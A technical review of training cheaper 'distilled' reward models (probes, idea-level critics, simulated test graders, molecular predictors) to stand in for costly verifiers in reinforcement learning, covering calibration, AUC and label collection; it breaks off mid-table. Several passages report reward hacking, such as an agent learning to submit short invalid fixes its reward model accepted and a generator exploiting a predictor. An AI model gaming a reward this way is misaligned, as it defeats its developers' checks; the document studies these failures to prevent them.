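A probe on a small model can achieve a high AUC even on claims about people the model has little information about, because AUC compares claims about different subjects. The probe can do well by giving lower scores to claims about unfamiliar subjects or to kinds of facts that are harder to guess. This may not help with GRPO, which compares answers to the same prompt. For example, a probe that gives every claim about the engraver's birth year a low score may correctly rank one below a claim about the capital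 of France, yet be unable to rank eight possible birth years against each other.

The template datasets come closer to the comparison that GRPO makes, because they include true and false versions of the same statement. INTRA scored 99.0 with Llama on statements about which country a city is in. On CounterFact, which covers a wider range of facts, it scored 79.1 with Llama and 61.0 with Phi-4-mini. Most of these subjects are well known, and Vazhentsev and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers tuned their methods to such datasets. No result in the study shows how well a probe chooses between several plausible answers about an obscure person.

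The labels also have limits. For PopQA, a program compared Llama's answers with reference answers, and a language model rewrote Llama's answers as claims. For WildHallucinations, the larger Llama-3.1-70B judged the claims against evidence. If it misreads a passage in the same way as the smaller Llama model, the test counts their shared mistake as a success. A filter also removed claims that don't make sense alone, including about half of those from UHead and X-Fact. Claims in real rollouts are often messier than the remaining ones.

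False claims are also rarer in some of these sets, which affects how useful a warning is. On WildHallucinations, INTRA's average precision across thresholds was about 42% with Llama, so more than half of its warnings would typically be false alarms. A reward that averages scores over many claims can tolerate false alarms better than one that fails a whole answer for a single flagged claim.

### What the policy can learn from such a judge

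The evidence is strongest for facts that the policy has in its weights but doesn't state reliably. If the policy gives the right date in five of eight rollouts and the judge rates that date as more plausible than the others, training on the reward makes the right answer more frequent. The corrections that Gemma wrote without a source are examples, and the change in Amal Clooney's birthday probably is too.

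Even when the policy and the judge both lack a fact, such as the engraver's birth year, the reward can teach the policy to leave it out. Over many prompts, the policy can learn which kinds of details it usually gets wrong, but only if some rollouts omit them. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* recommends measuring how much the reward varies across the starting policy's outputs before training, because a probe can be accurate on test data and still give almost every rollout the same score.

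The main weakness of judging from memory is confident mistakes. Suppose a town hall is the work of a little-known architect, but the pretraining data usually credits a famous one. Seven of eight rollouts name the famous architect, and a judge built from the same weights scores those seven 0.9 and the one correct rollout 0.2.

| Rollout | Search-based reward | Advantage | Reward from memory | Advantage |
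|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous architect (seven rollouts, each) | 0 | −0.38 | 0.9 | +0.38 |
| Correct architect | 1 | +2.65 | 0.2 | −2.65 |

The judge pushes training toward the wrong answer, and after enough steps the correct one may disappear from the rollouts. Labels can prevent this for the claims they cover. KLCF's checklist, for example, would include the correct architect if the base model had named him once and Wikipedia agreed. Labels offer little protection for other buildings. Confident mistakes are not rare, either. Gemma maintained 39% of its unsupported claims even after being told that a grader had flagged them, though some of those claims may have been true but hard to confirm.

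An accurate outside verifier can teach a policy to decline when it is likely to be wrong, so honesty doesn't require a reward tied to what the policy knows. *KARL* (2026) includes as a baseline a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. A policy that is right with probability p has an expected reward of 2p − 1 for answering, so it does better to decline whenever p is below one half. Because p already reflects the policy's knowledge, the verifier doesn't need access to that knowledge. According to Bottman and Oblomkov, *KARL* found that a fixed reward of this kind can lock in too much declining early in training, but such rewards don't reward confident mistakes. Low cost is therefore a better argument for judging claims from memory than honesty is.

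A larger judge from another model family would catch more of the policy's confident mistakes. GPT-4.1's lead of about 12 points over the small models, when all of them answered from memory, gives some idea of the possible gain. A larger judge costs more to run than a probe, and it would still repeat misconceptions that are common across models' training data. Prasad and colleagues suggest using the expensive verifier when a probe's confidence is low. That would help with the engraver, but not with the architect, because the judge's confidence there is too high to trigger the verifier.

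## Distilled models that predict the result of an experiment or simulation

A distilled model that predicts an experiment's result has to estimate from a short description what hours of training would show. It mostly lacks computation, rather than the information missing to a closed-book judge of the engraver's birth year. Bai and colleagues trained models they call idea-level critics to predict whether a proposed change will improve a machine-learning program.

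### Training a critic on measured outcomes

Gemini-3.1-Pro, a general-purpose Google model from February 2026, proposed changes to existing programs and wrote the code for them. Bai and colleagues ran the resulting programs and collected about 28,000 pairs, each with a parent program, a modified child and a label of improve, tie or lose. They used about 12,500 pairs for the first stage of training and for evaluation. Every parent in that pool had 20 children, and the researchers dropped parents with fewer than three children that improved on them. That filter helps explain why 58.4% of the pairs are improvements.

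The critic receives a description of each program instead of its code. Gemini writes this description from the finished code in neutral terms, with instructions not to judge the program or guess its score. The description omits the persuasive claims in the original proposal and shows how the idea was implemented. The critic also receives a list of criteria that another language model wrote once for each task.

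Bai and colleagues trained the critics to reason using critiques that Gemini wrote. For each pair, they sampled eight critiques without showing Gemini the result, and kept one that reached the correct label if any did. That worked for 44.4% of the pairs. For another 31.6%, Gemini reached the correct label after a hint that ruled out its most common wrong answer. For the remaining 23.9%, they showed Gemini the result and asked for reasoning that led to it.

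Those last critiques may teach the critic to make up reasons. In one example from the paper, a change to a method for compressing language models lowered the model's prediction error by about 1%. A critic that could not see the result argued that the change would make no difference, and a copy that could see it praised the change, both with technical arguments that sound competent.

The researchers fine-tuned two open models, Qwen-3.5-9B and Qwen-3.5-35B, on about 11,000 critiques. They then trained both with GRPO on about 15,500 further pairs, with a reward of +1 for the right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. These pairs included equal numbers of improvements, ties and losses so that the critic would not learn to give the most common answer every time.

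The critic must compare parent and child on every criterion before giving a verdict, but it can weight the criteria freely. After fine-tuning, it got 55.6% of three-way verdicts right, and a version with free-form reasoning got 54.6%. GRPO then raised the critic's accuracy to 60.7% but lowered the free-form version's to 40.3%, as the free-form critiques became shorter and relied on superficial shortcuts.

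### What an accuracy of 60% means here

The finished critics gave the right three-way verdict on 60.7% (9B) and 63.3% (35B) of about 1,500 evaluation pairs, compared with 46.6% for Gemini-3.1-Pro. Always answering "improve" would score about 58%. DeepSeek-GRM-27B, a general-purpose reward model, seems to have done almost exactly that. It scored 58.1%, and its F1 of 73.6 matches that of always answering "improve".

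The critics look better on the simpler question of whether the child improves or not, which is the one that decides the reward. If 58.4% of the evaluation pairs are improvements, the published accuracy and F1 scores imply how often each model answers "improve" in each case:

| Model | Three-way accuracy | Improve-or-not accuracy | "Improve" when true | "Improve" when false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
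| Always "improve" | 58% | 58% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 46.6% | 54.3% | 58% | 51% |
| Free-form 9B critic after GRPO | 40.3% | 49.1% | 41% | 40% |
| 9B critic | 60.7% | 66.7% | 88% | 64% |
| 35B critic | 63.3% | 68.5% | 83% | 51% |

The free-form critic can no longer distinguish improvements from other ideas, and Gemini barely can. The two finished critics can to some extent, but they still accept more than half of the ideas that don't work.

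The comparison is a little unfair to Gemini because the evaluation set draws equally from the three groups of critiques, and two of those groups contain only pairs that Gemini had already got wrong eight times. On the easiest group, Gemini scored 72.4% and the 35B critic scored 71.4%. Weighting the groups by their real shares gives about 51% for Gemini and 65% for the critic, which reduces the critic's lead from 17 points to 13.

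### Choosing which ideas to test

The least risky use of such a critic is to decide which experiments to run. Bai and colleagues added theirs to OpenEvolve, which improves code by repeatedly proposing and testing changes. In each round, Gemini proposed 16 ideas, the critic wrote 16 critiques of each, and the system ran only the idea with the best average verdict. Every method got 30 real runs per task.

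| How the idea was chosen | Average, 11 domains | Average, 20 unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No screening | 38.77 | 30.44 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 39.85 | 32.12 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B, untrained | 39.22 | 32.51 |
| 9B critic | 41.51 | 34.24 |
| 35B critic | 41.38 | 34.18 |

The gain of 2.7 points over no screening is modest, and about half of it comes from the language-model domain, where the score rose from 18 to 33. Screening with the untrained 9B model produced the same rise, so the rise did not depend on the experimental labels. On the 20 tasks the critics had not seen in training, the labels seem to add about 1.7 points for the 9B model.

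Models that haven't been trained to predict results can also be useful for this. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) had language models choose among an agent's candidate programs, with earlier results as context. The agent's average score on a research benchmark rose from 0.684 to 0.711, and to 0.729 when the language model could also run small pilot experiments, which provide some outside evidence with a fraction of the compute. Both versions matched the unguided agent's 24-hour result in about 15 hours.

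A bad choice in this setting wastes one run, but the system still measures whatever it picks, so it never records a failed idea as a success. Using the critic's verdict as the reward removes that protection.

### Rewarding the policy with predictions

To train a policy that proposes ideas, Bai and colleagues kept the critic frozen and had it judge each idea 16 times. If at most three of the 16 verdicts disagreed with the majority, the majority decided the reward. Otherwise the system ran the experiment. It ran experiments for 36.3% of the ideas, so a budget of 10,000 experiments lasted about 110 training steps instead of 40.

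| Policy | Before training | All ideas tested (40 steps) | Critic and tests (110 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 18.75 | 19.57 | 25.21 |
| Qwen-3.5-35B | 18.67 | 19.29 | 24.55 |

Forty steps of training on real results barely changed either policy, so the benefit probably comes largely from training for longer. A run of 110 steps with every idea tested would need about 28,000 experiments. Without that run, nobody knows how much the critic's errors hurt training. The factor of 2.75 also counts only experiments. Gemini still had to implement and summarize all 256 ideas in each step, and the critic had to write 4,096 critiques.

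On the evaluation set, the rule for doubtful cases sent about 30% of the ideas to a real test, and these included about 70% of the critic's errors. Those figures only make sense if a majority vote is much more accurate than a single critique. A single critique from the 35B critic is wrong on 37% of ideas. If the vote were wrong as often, 86% of the doubtful cases would have to be errors.

Errors that get past the rule can also affect later steps. When all 16 ideas for a program earn +1, one of them becomes the new parent. If those rewards came from the critic, a program that nobody has run can become the baseline for the next ideas.

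Bai and colleagues also trained the 35B policy without any experiments. They report that its scores generally rose over 160 steps, but they show this for only two selected tasks. These results are evidence that the critic's verdicts contain a usable signal, but they give little indication of whether the signal would hold up across the whole benchmark or over a longer run.

### Why an inaccurate reward can still teach

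A critic that accepts too many ideas does less harm than one might expect, because GRPO subtracts the group average. What matters is how much more often the critic accepts good ideas than bad ones. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives the average difference in advantage between good and bad rollouts:

gap = J / σ, where J = P(accept | good) − P(accept | bad)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and J is Youden's index. The policy learns nothing from the verdicts when J is zero, and it learns the wrong thing when J is negative. By the estimates above, J is about 0.07 for Gemini, 0.25 for the 9B critic and 0.3 for the 35B critic.

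Suppose half of the ideas are good. A perfect verifier gives a gap of 2 between good and bad ideas, and the 35B critic gives about 0.67. Because noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the critic would need about nine times as many rollouts for an equally clear signal. The extra rollouts are worthwhile if an experiment takes hours and a critique takes seconds.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tested the effect of errors by corrupting unit-test verdicts at fixed rates while training a model to write code. With 5% of correct programs rejected and 5% of wrong ones accepted, the model's mean test reward peaked at 0.892. When those rates were 15% and 50%, which is close to the 35B critic's estimated rates, it peaked at 0.886. But it still reached 0.781 when both rates were 50%, which makes the verdicts random. Much of the score must therefore come from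 the model's starting ability or other parts of the training, and the experiment can only show how verdict errors affect the last 0.11.

Predictions with realistic errors can work too. In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) stopped coding agents partway through a task and scored the unfinished work against task-specific criteria. A stronger model had written the criteria after comparing earlier attempts with their test results. The scores agreed with the real tests on only about 60–65% of pairs of attempts. Even so, agents trained on these scores solved 51.6% of test problems, against 49.7% for agents trained on complete attempts with real tests, and used 52.7% fewer tokens. Some of this success depends on discarding groups of attempts that look alike, and on not dividing by the standard deviation, which would magnify tiny differences between scores. The scorer also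 reads the real output of the commands the agent has run so far, which an idea-level critic doesn't have.

The 35B critic's approvals are less reliable when good ideas are rare. If only 10% of proposals work and the critic's error rates stay the same, about 15% of the ideas it accepts will be real improvements. Good ideas will probably become rarer as a program gets better and the easy gains run out.

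The formula also assumes that errors are random. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) points out that a policy can learn to trigger an error only if it is systematic. A critic that overrates a fashionable technique makes the same error every time the technique appears, and more rollouts only reinforce it. The critic and the policy here also started from the same Qwen model, so they may well overrate the same techniques.

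### Writing the test report before the verdict

*SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) replaces the execution of software tests with predictions from a language model. The policy is an agent that fixes reported bugs in real code repositories. Checking a fix normally requires a container, an isolated copy of the project with all the software it depends on, and storing and running thousands of containers takes a lot of storage and computation. An ordinary program still carries out the agent's file reads and edits exactly, while one language model predicts what its other commands would print. A second language model, the reward model, predicts whether the final fix passes the tests.

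Some reward models for code, such as SWE-RM, read the agent's work and output a probability of success. SWE-World's reward model first reasons through the code, then writes a simulated report saying which tests pass, and finally gives a reward of 1 or 0. The reward is 0 if any test fails. The model learned to do this from 21,000 real test results, half of them passes. A larger model that could see each result wrote the reasoning leading up to it, and another model filtered out reasoning that gave the result away.

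The reward model also reads the tests and the reference solution, both hidden from the agent, so its task is closer to grading against an answer key than to forecasting. Its verdicts matched the real test results 75.4% of the time with 32 billion parameters and 77.0% with 72 billion. GLM-4.7, a general model that Sun and colleagues prompted without further training, reached 76.8%.

Written reasoning raised the reward model's accuracy from 57.8% to 71.2% in a comparison on 4,000 training examples. It also kept reinforcement learning stable. Without it, the agent learned within about 20 steps to submit short, invalid fixes that the reward model accepted.

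Before this training, the agent, built on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, solved 6.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. Imitating stronger agents' simulated sessions, filtered by the reward model, raised that to 52.0%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 55.0%. All of these final scores come from real tests. Imitating sessions with simulated execution worked as well as imitating sessions with real execution (52.2% and 51.4%). Sun and colleagues don't make the same comparison for reinforcement learning, so its three-point gain shows that the predicted reward can improve the agent, but not how much the agent would have gained from real tests.

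They also report 68.2% when the reward model picks the best of eight attempts. The reward model sees the reference solution while choosing, so a developer couldn't expect that result on a new bug. This isn't a problem in training, where reference solutions already exist.

### Refreshing the predictor with new simulations

Drug designers have used learned predictors as rewards for longer, and they usually keep the simulator involved. *Optimal Molecular Design* (Loeffler, Wan et al., 2024) used reinforcement learning to train a generator of molecules that should bind strongly to a given protein. The teacher is ESMACS, a physical simulation that models the movement of the molecule and the protein ten times and estimates a binding energy, where lower values mean stronger binding. A follow-up that used the same settings, *Generative Active Learning for Molecular Design with REINVENT* (Klähn, Loeffler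 et al., 2026), simulated about 5,500 molecules in roughly 46,000 GPU hours, or more than eight GPU hours each.

Loeffler and colleagues first simulated 10,000 molecules and trained a neural network to predict the energy from the molecule's structure. Then they repeated a cycle:

1. The generator trains for 300 to 500 steps, with the network's prediction as the main part of its reward, and produces tens of thousands of molecules.
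2. A program groups the molecules by similarity and picks those with the best predictions from each group.
3. The simulator evaluates the chosen molecules, 250 or 500 of them in the experiments on a coronavirus protein.
4. The network trains again on all the results so far.

At first, in the run with 250 new simulations per cycle, the simulation confirmed only 11% of the generated molecules that the predictor rated as strong binders. In the run with 500, it confirmed 7%. Those shares fell further after the first cycle, as the generator moved away from the original molecules, then rose to 62% and 39%. After seven cycles, both runs had found molecules whose binding energies matched the best of the original 10,000 or beat it by up to 5 kcal/mol. The smaller run needed 1,750 new simulations.

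The predictor did much better on a second protein, whose binding pocket is narrow. A molecule can fit into that pocket in only one way, so its structure alone is a good guide to the energy. The coronavirus protein has a wide, open pocket where molecules settle in different positions, and the network is given no description of the pocket.

Without other constraints, the generator also began to exploit the predictor by producing molecules with very long carbon chains, which scored highly but which chemists would not want. Loeffler and colleagues added a score for resemblance to known drugs, partly to keep the generator to molecules that the predictor could score reliably.

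Refreshing the network corrects its errors relative to the simulator, but not the simulator's own errors. On 1,014 known inhibitors of the second protein, the rank correlation between ESMACS and laboratory measurements was just 0.33. Nobody synthesized the new molecules in this study, so their strong binding has been shown only in simulation.

A predictor may work better when it only chooses which molecules to score than when it also supplies rewards. *Sample efficient reinforcement learning with active learning for molecular design* (Dodds, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared ways to use 30,000 calls to a less compute-intensive program that scores molecules by their shape. Reinforcement learning without a predictor found 35 distinct families of good molecules. When a predictor chose which half of each batch to score and supplied the rewards for the other half, it found 48. When the predictor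 only chose, and the policy learned only from the program's scores, it found 147.

The predictor in that study was fairly accurate on average, but its early errors influenced the policy, which then generated the next molecules for the predictor to score. Using the predictor only to select which molecules to test breaks that loop. Bai and colleagues did not test this option for policy training. They could have generated many more ideas with the policy, used the critic to choose which ones to run, and trained on the measured results.

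### Proposals unlike the training data

A predictor of experiments always has something to reason from, unlike a closed-book judge that doesn't know a birth year. It can therefore give a confident but wrong answer about a proposal unlike any it has seen, as with the long carbon chains.

There is little evidence on how far the idea-level critics generalize. Their evaluation pairs come from the same pool as their training pairs, which has 20 variants of each program, and Bai and colleagues give no separate accuracy for new tasks. The search scores on 20 unseen tasks are encouraging, but the sample is small. During policy training, the system sent 36.3% of ideas to a real test, compared with about 30% on the evaluation set, which suggests that the policy's ideas were somewhat less like the critics' training data than Gemini's were. Agreement among 16 critiques is weak evidence that a prediction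 is right, because all 16 come from one model and can share the same error.

New results can make the predictor, or critic, better at judging similar proposals. Bai and colleagues tested this on four tasks by updating two critics during a search, with no extra experiments. In one method, a copy of the critic was given the measured scores, and the critic learned to imitate the copy's reasoning. This improved the final program on all four tasks for both critics. Rewarding the critic for correct verdicts helped in only half of the cases. Bai and colleagues suggest that as improvements become rare, a critic can be right most of the time by predicting failure, which doesn't help the search choose what to try next.

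Earlier results can also go straight into the prompt. *TasteVal* (2026) gives language models the descriptions and scores of previous experiments in a project and has them predict the score of the next one. Current models have closed about half of the gap between the error from repeating the last score and the smallest error that experimental noise allows. *TasteVal* projects that models will close 90% of the gap by October 2030 if they keep improving at the present rate.

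## Collecting labels, training the distilled model and testing it before use

How a developer should collect labels depends on what makes a distilled model good. The usual measure of quality is best-of-n selection, in which the policy produces several outputs, the distilled model picks one, and the developer counts how often the pick is right. However, a model that does well on this measure can still ruin a training run.

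### Two reward models that looked equally good

The best controlled evidence comes from software repair. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models to predict whether a coding agent had fixed a bug. The teacher is a test suite, which fails on the original code and should pass once the bug is gone. Because running tests is an experiment, the results apply most directly to models that predict experimental outcomes, and less directly to models that judge facts from memory. The reward model reads the agent's whole session and its final patch, then answers yes or no. Its score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

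Two early versions, A and B, did almost equally well at best-of-n selection, raising the share of solved problems by 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points respectively. When they were used as rewards, the policy trained with A improved smoothly, but training with B became unstable and collapsed.

Best-of-n selection depends only on which output gets the top score, but reinforcement learning uses the scores of all the outputs. Shum and colleagues therefore added two measures. AUC, already used to evaluate probes, is here the chance that a correct output scores higher than a wrong one, with ties counting as half. Expected calibration error (ECE) compares scores with results. It groups outputs with similar scores into bins, takes the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of correct outputs, and averages the gaps:

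ECE = Σ (outputs in bin / all outputs) × |share correct in bin − average score in bin|

Suppose a model scores ten claims. It gives five of them 0.9, and three of those are true. It gives the other five 0.2, and one of those is true. The gaps between the score and the fraction of true claims are 0.3 and 0, so the ECE is 0.15. The ten claims form 24 pairs of one true and one false claim. The true claim scores higher in 12 pairs and ties in 10. Ties count as half, so the AUC is 17/24, or 0.71. If the model gave 0.6 instead of 0.9, the ECE would fall to 0, but the AUC would stay at 0.71 because the order is the same.

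A's AUC was 0.095 higher than B's, and B's calibration error was about three times A's. They also differed in their training data, though both were trained on 20,000 sessions. A's sessions had two successes for every failure and came from several policies and datasets. B's had one success for every four failures and came from a single dataset and from policies other than the one B would score. The comparison shows that best-of-n selection can miss a serious fault, but because it covers only one pair of models and three things changed at once, it doesn't show which fault caused the collapse.

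The flat score of 0.3 for the engraver's birth years is perfectly calibrated if 30% of such claims are right, yet the policy learns nothing from it. This is a counterexample to Shum and colleagues' argument that a calibrated reward gives the same expected update as the true labels. Some miscalibration is also harmless, since adding 0.2 to every score would spoil the calibration but leave every group-relative advantage unchanged.

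For group-relative training, the most useful measure is probably AUC within each prompt, which compares only rollouts that answer the same prompt. Shum and colleagues pool 16,000 sessions from 500 problems to calculate AUC, so a model can raise its AUC just by recognizing which problems are hard.

### Whose outputs to label

The distilled model will score the policy's outputs, so those are the natural ones to label. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) found that reward models trained on the policy's own outputs produced better policies than those trained on other outputs. The reward models trained on the policy's own outputs also did better than a larger model that was only prompted.

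Shum and colleagues compared sources of training sessions for reward models, using two Alibaba coding models, Qwen3-Coder-Flash and the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max. For each coding model, they trained reward models on its own sessions, on sessions from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, or on a mixture.

| Labelled sessions | Flash: AUC | Flash: ECE | Flash: best of 32 | Max: AUC | Max: ECE | Max: best of 32 |
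|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 0.785 | 0.148 | 58.6% | 0.727 | 0.067 | 71.0% |
| Claude | 0.778 | 0.113 | 58.2% | 0.728 | 0.145 | 70.6% |
| Mixture | 0.804 | 0.033 | 59.6% | 0.751 | 0.082 | 70.2% |

Using another model's sessions barely changed the AUC, and the mixture raised it by about 0.02. This seems to conflict with the result of Aggarwal and colleagues, but they compared trained policies, while the table shows performance on a fixed set of sessions. A small difference on that fixed set may grow once the policy starts to change.

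A sensible labelled set therefore consists mostly of the current policy's outputs, sampled with the prompts and temperature that training will use, plus some from earlier versions and other model families to cover mistakes the policy doesn't make yet. Outputs from a stronger model are also useful, because the policy should improve during training. *Checking the Checkers* cites a verifier, working without reference answers, whose rejection rate for wrong outputs fell from 68% to 17% as the model producing them got stronger. None of these studies establishes the exact proportions.

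The developer also has to choose prompts. *AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) sampled eight solutions to each mathematics question and dropped the questions where all eight were right or all eight were wrong. This concentrates the training data on prompts where the reward model must distinguish good rollouts from bad ones, but it also removes the policy's most consistent mistakes. If all eight rollouts wrongly credit the town hall to the famous architect, the filter discards an example that could have taught the distilled model to give that answer a low score. A developer worried about shared errors should keep some of these prompts, especially as the teacher has already checked them.

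### Claims that the evidence doesn't settle

A search-based teacher often finds no evidence that settles a claim. *LLMpedia* (2026), which checks encyclopedic text that a language model wrote from memory, instructs its judge to mark a claim "refuted" only if the evidence contains a statement that contradicts it. If the evidence neither supports nor contradicts the claim, the verdict must be "insufficient". Without this rule, a judge can treat missing evidence as refutation and inflate the measured rate of false claims.

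The developer then has to decide how to treat the "insufficient" cases in training. VeriScore counts them as unsupported, while Li and colleagues left them out when they trained KLCF's truthfulness model. This choice can change the distilled model's scores a lot. Suppose that for some kind of claim the teacher finds support 30% of the time, a contradiction 10% of the time, and insufficient evidence 60% of the time. The best distilled model would score such a claim 0.3 if the insufficient cases count as unsupported, and 0.3/0.4, or 0.75, if the developer drops them.

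Labeling claims that the sources don't settle as unsupported teaches the model to predict what the sources cover. In KLCF's data, about four in five of the resulting negative labels would have gone to claims that Wikipedia didn't settle. Dropping these claims leaves the model untrained on a kind of claim that will keep appearing in rollouts, so it may score invented details about obscure subjects far too high.

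Training the model to predict all three verdicts avoids a permanent choice. The reward can then be

R = P(supported) − a × P(refuted) − b × P(insufficient)

The developer can change the penalties a and b without collecting new labels. A high b discourages obscure claims, including true ones, while a low b does little to discourage made-up claims that nobody can check.

A fixed rule should set the reward for refusals and for answers that contain no checkable claim. *EAVer* (2026), which trains a verifier that runs its own searches, removes both from its test data. That makes sense when measuring a verifier, but a policy in training will produce such answers, and without a fixed rule their reward would come from a distilled model that hasn't been tested on them.

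### How many labels to buy

Shum and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than 5,000 sessions sometimes picked worse outputs as the number of attempts grew. Each extra attempt is another chance for a wrong output to score too high. Models trained on more than 20,000 sessions generally picked better outputs with more attempts. Going from 25,000 to 100,000 sessions improved selection only slightly, but the scores separated right outputs from wrong ones more clearly and calibration kept improving. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.481 with 500 sessions, about seven times the figure for 100,000.

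These numbers don't transfer directly to other tasks. One coding session is a long and varied input with a single label, while one answer checked by VeriScore yields about 23 labelled claims. Labelling 20,000 answers at 100 seconds each would take 556 hours and produce about 460,000 claim labels. If each label required a 15-minute experiment, 20,000 labels would take 5,000 hours.

Buying labels in batches is safer. After each batch, the developer trains on an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of the labels so far, and plots the within-prompt AUC. If the curve is still rising, more labels should help. If it has levelled off at a poor value, a larger model is worth trying first, since a small one may have too little capacity to use the labels. If that doesn't help, the model probably lacks the information to do better, as with birth years, and the money is better spent on adding evidence to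 its input.

### The ratio of right to wrong examples

Shum and colleagues also varied the ratio of successes to failures while keeping the total number of sessions fixed.

| Successes to failures | Flash: AUC | Flash: ECE | Max: AUC | Max: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.805 | 0.080 | 0.755 | 0.121 |
| 1:1 | 0.782 | 0.132 | 0.734 | 0.157 |
| 1:2 | 0.789 | 0.235 | 0.736 | 0.371 |
| 1:4 | 0.789 | 0.185 | 0.742 | 0.299 |
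| 1:8 | 0.778 | 0.349 | 0.738 | 0.541 |

They recommend a 2:1 ratio of successes to failures, which had the best AUC and ECE for both policies. But the ratio changed the AUC by less than 0.03, and best-of-32 selection for Max was slightly better with 1:4 (71.8%) than with 2:1 (71.0%). The ratio had a large effect on calibration, probably mostly because the reward model learned the wrong base rate. At 1:8, only 11% of the training sessions were successes, whereas Flash solves about 52% of the test problems and Max 67%. A model that always answered 0.11 would have an ECE of about 0.41 on Flash and 0.56 on Max, which is close to the measured values.

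A developer can correct this without retraining by converting each score to odds and multiplying by the odds of success in use divided by the odds of success in the training data. Suppose a model trained on one success for every four failures gives a score of 0.3, and the policy in use is right half the time. The score's odds are 0.43 and the correction factor is 1/0.25, or 4, so the corrected odds are 1.71, which correspond to a score of 0.63. The correction keeps the scores in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change.

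The developer can therefore choose the training ratio based on which examples are scarce. Where false claims are rare, as in KLCF's data, the developer can include more of them and correct the scores afterwards. Test data should keep the natural proportions, because they determine how many of the model's warnings are false alarms. Testing at these proportions also shows whether the model has merely become stricter. *EAVer* guards against this in training by including corrections in both directions, so that its verifier can't improve by calling every claim unsupported.

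### Which weights to start from

The evidence on shared errors favours building the distilled model from a different family than the policy. A larger model from the policy's own family is not a substitute. Lu and colleagues found that models that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families.

The probes that Prasad and colleagues built on the policy's original weights are one exception. In their training experiment, Shum and colleagues started both the reward model and the policy from Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the training still worked. Their labels came from running code, and the reward model could check much of a patch by reading it. A shared starting point is riskier when the judgment depends on remembered facts.

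Labels usually cost far more than fine-tuning, so a developer can train two distilled models on the same labels, one from the policy's family and one from another. Comparing the two models later helps test for shared errors.

### A verdict alone or a verdict with reasoning

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared judges that reason before choosing the better of two stories with judges that answer at once. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed test set at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But training with the judges that answered at once produced the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons.

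When the policy and judge each had 4 billion parameters, the policy trained with the reasoning judge peaked at a rating of 803, based on pairwise comparisons by a larger reference judge, and then fell to 501. The other policy peaked at 961. In a separate experiment, less accurate checkpoints from partway through the reasoning judge's training sometimes worked better as reward models than the finished judge.

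Raychev and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the comparison. The reasoning judges were trained by reinforcement learning and the others by imitating labels, so the training method could explain the difference. The reference judge also answers without reasoning, was trained by imitation and belongs to the same Qwen family, so it may favor the same answers as the judges that won. A small follow-up with another reference judge was inconclusive.

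Sun and colleagues found the opposite in SWE-World, where reasoning raised the accuracy of predicted test results and prevented collapse. This may be because someone predicting a test result can trace what the code does, while someone judging a story has less to work out. For the engraver's birth year, reasoning may only produce a convincing argument for the wrong answer. A verdict alone is the better default for claims judged from memory. It is also faster, and its probability provides a graded score, which a reasoning judge may need several samples to produce.

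For tasks that require reasoning, imitating a larger model's reasoning may not be enough. Raychev and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter judge was right 60.0% of the time before training, 64.7% after imitating a larger model and 83.2% after reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues used both methods to train a verifier that checks solutions by running code. They kept only written checks that reached the correct verdict, though some of these may have reached it through bad reasoning. They fine-tuned on 15,000 of these checks, then continued with GRPO on 50,000 more examples.

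### Splitting the test data

If a developer splits claims at random, some claims about the engraver go into training and others into the test set. The model can then do well on the test by memorizing that claims about the engraver were usually false. To prevent this, the developer should put all claims about the same person, place or other entity on one side of the split.

Using different questions for training and testing does not fully separate the two sets, since two questions can depend on the same fact. *HALT* (2026), which trains a verifier to help a search agent decide when to stop, uses separate questions and also compares the Wikipedia pages behind them. The training data drew on 12,070 pages, and test questions from other datasets used almost none of these. *EAVer* compares fingerprints of each question and response with everything used in training and removes any matches. This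 removes copies, but it would not remove a new question about the same person.

Splitting by entity doesn't remove what the model learned in pretraining. *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?* (2025) raises this problem for a search technique in which a language model expands the query. The technique may work on fact-checking benchmarks because the model has already seen the facts, and may fail on new or obscure ones. A second test set should therefore contain only facts that became public after the model's pretraining cutoff.

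Suppose the within-prompt AUC is 0.90 for entities in the training labels, 0.80 for other entities and 0.58 for recent facts. The 0.58 mostly reflects patterns in the policy's mistakes, because neither the labels nor pretraining contained the recent facts. Most of the model's apparent skill would come from stored knowledge, although recent facts may also be harder for other reasons, such as unfamiliar names. Stored knowledge is still useful if training reuses the same prompts, so the developer should report all three scores, not just the lowest.

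For models that predict experiments, the equivalent is to keep all variants of one program on the same side of the train-test split and to hold out whole tasks. For models that read evidence, the test must use the same kind of evidence as training will. When Rajendhran and colleagues switched VeriFastScore from searches for each claim to searches for each sentence, its accuracy on claims fell by about 20% before they retrained it.

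### How much accuracy a small model can keep

A small model can reproduce most of an expensive verifier's performance in selecting answers. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Weaver, which combines 33 reward models and language-model judges. Weaver estimates each one's reliability mainly from how often they agree with one another, then calculates the probability that an answer is correct. A model of about 400 million parameters learns to predict that probability from the question and answer alone. The table gives the share of questions for which each method picks a correct answer from 100 candidates.

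| Method | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU College | MMLU Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, no selection | 78.0% | 42.9% | 82.6% | 69.9% |
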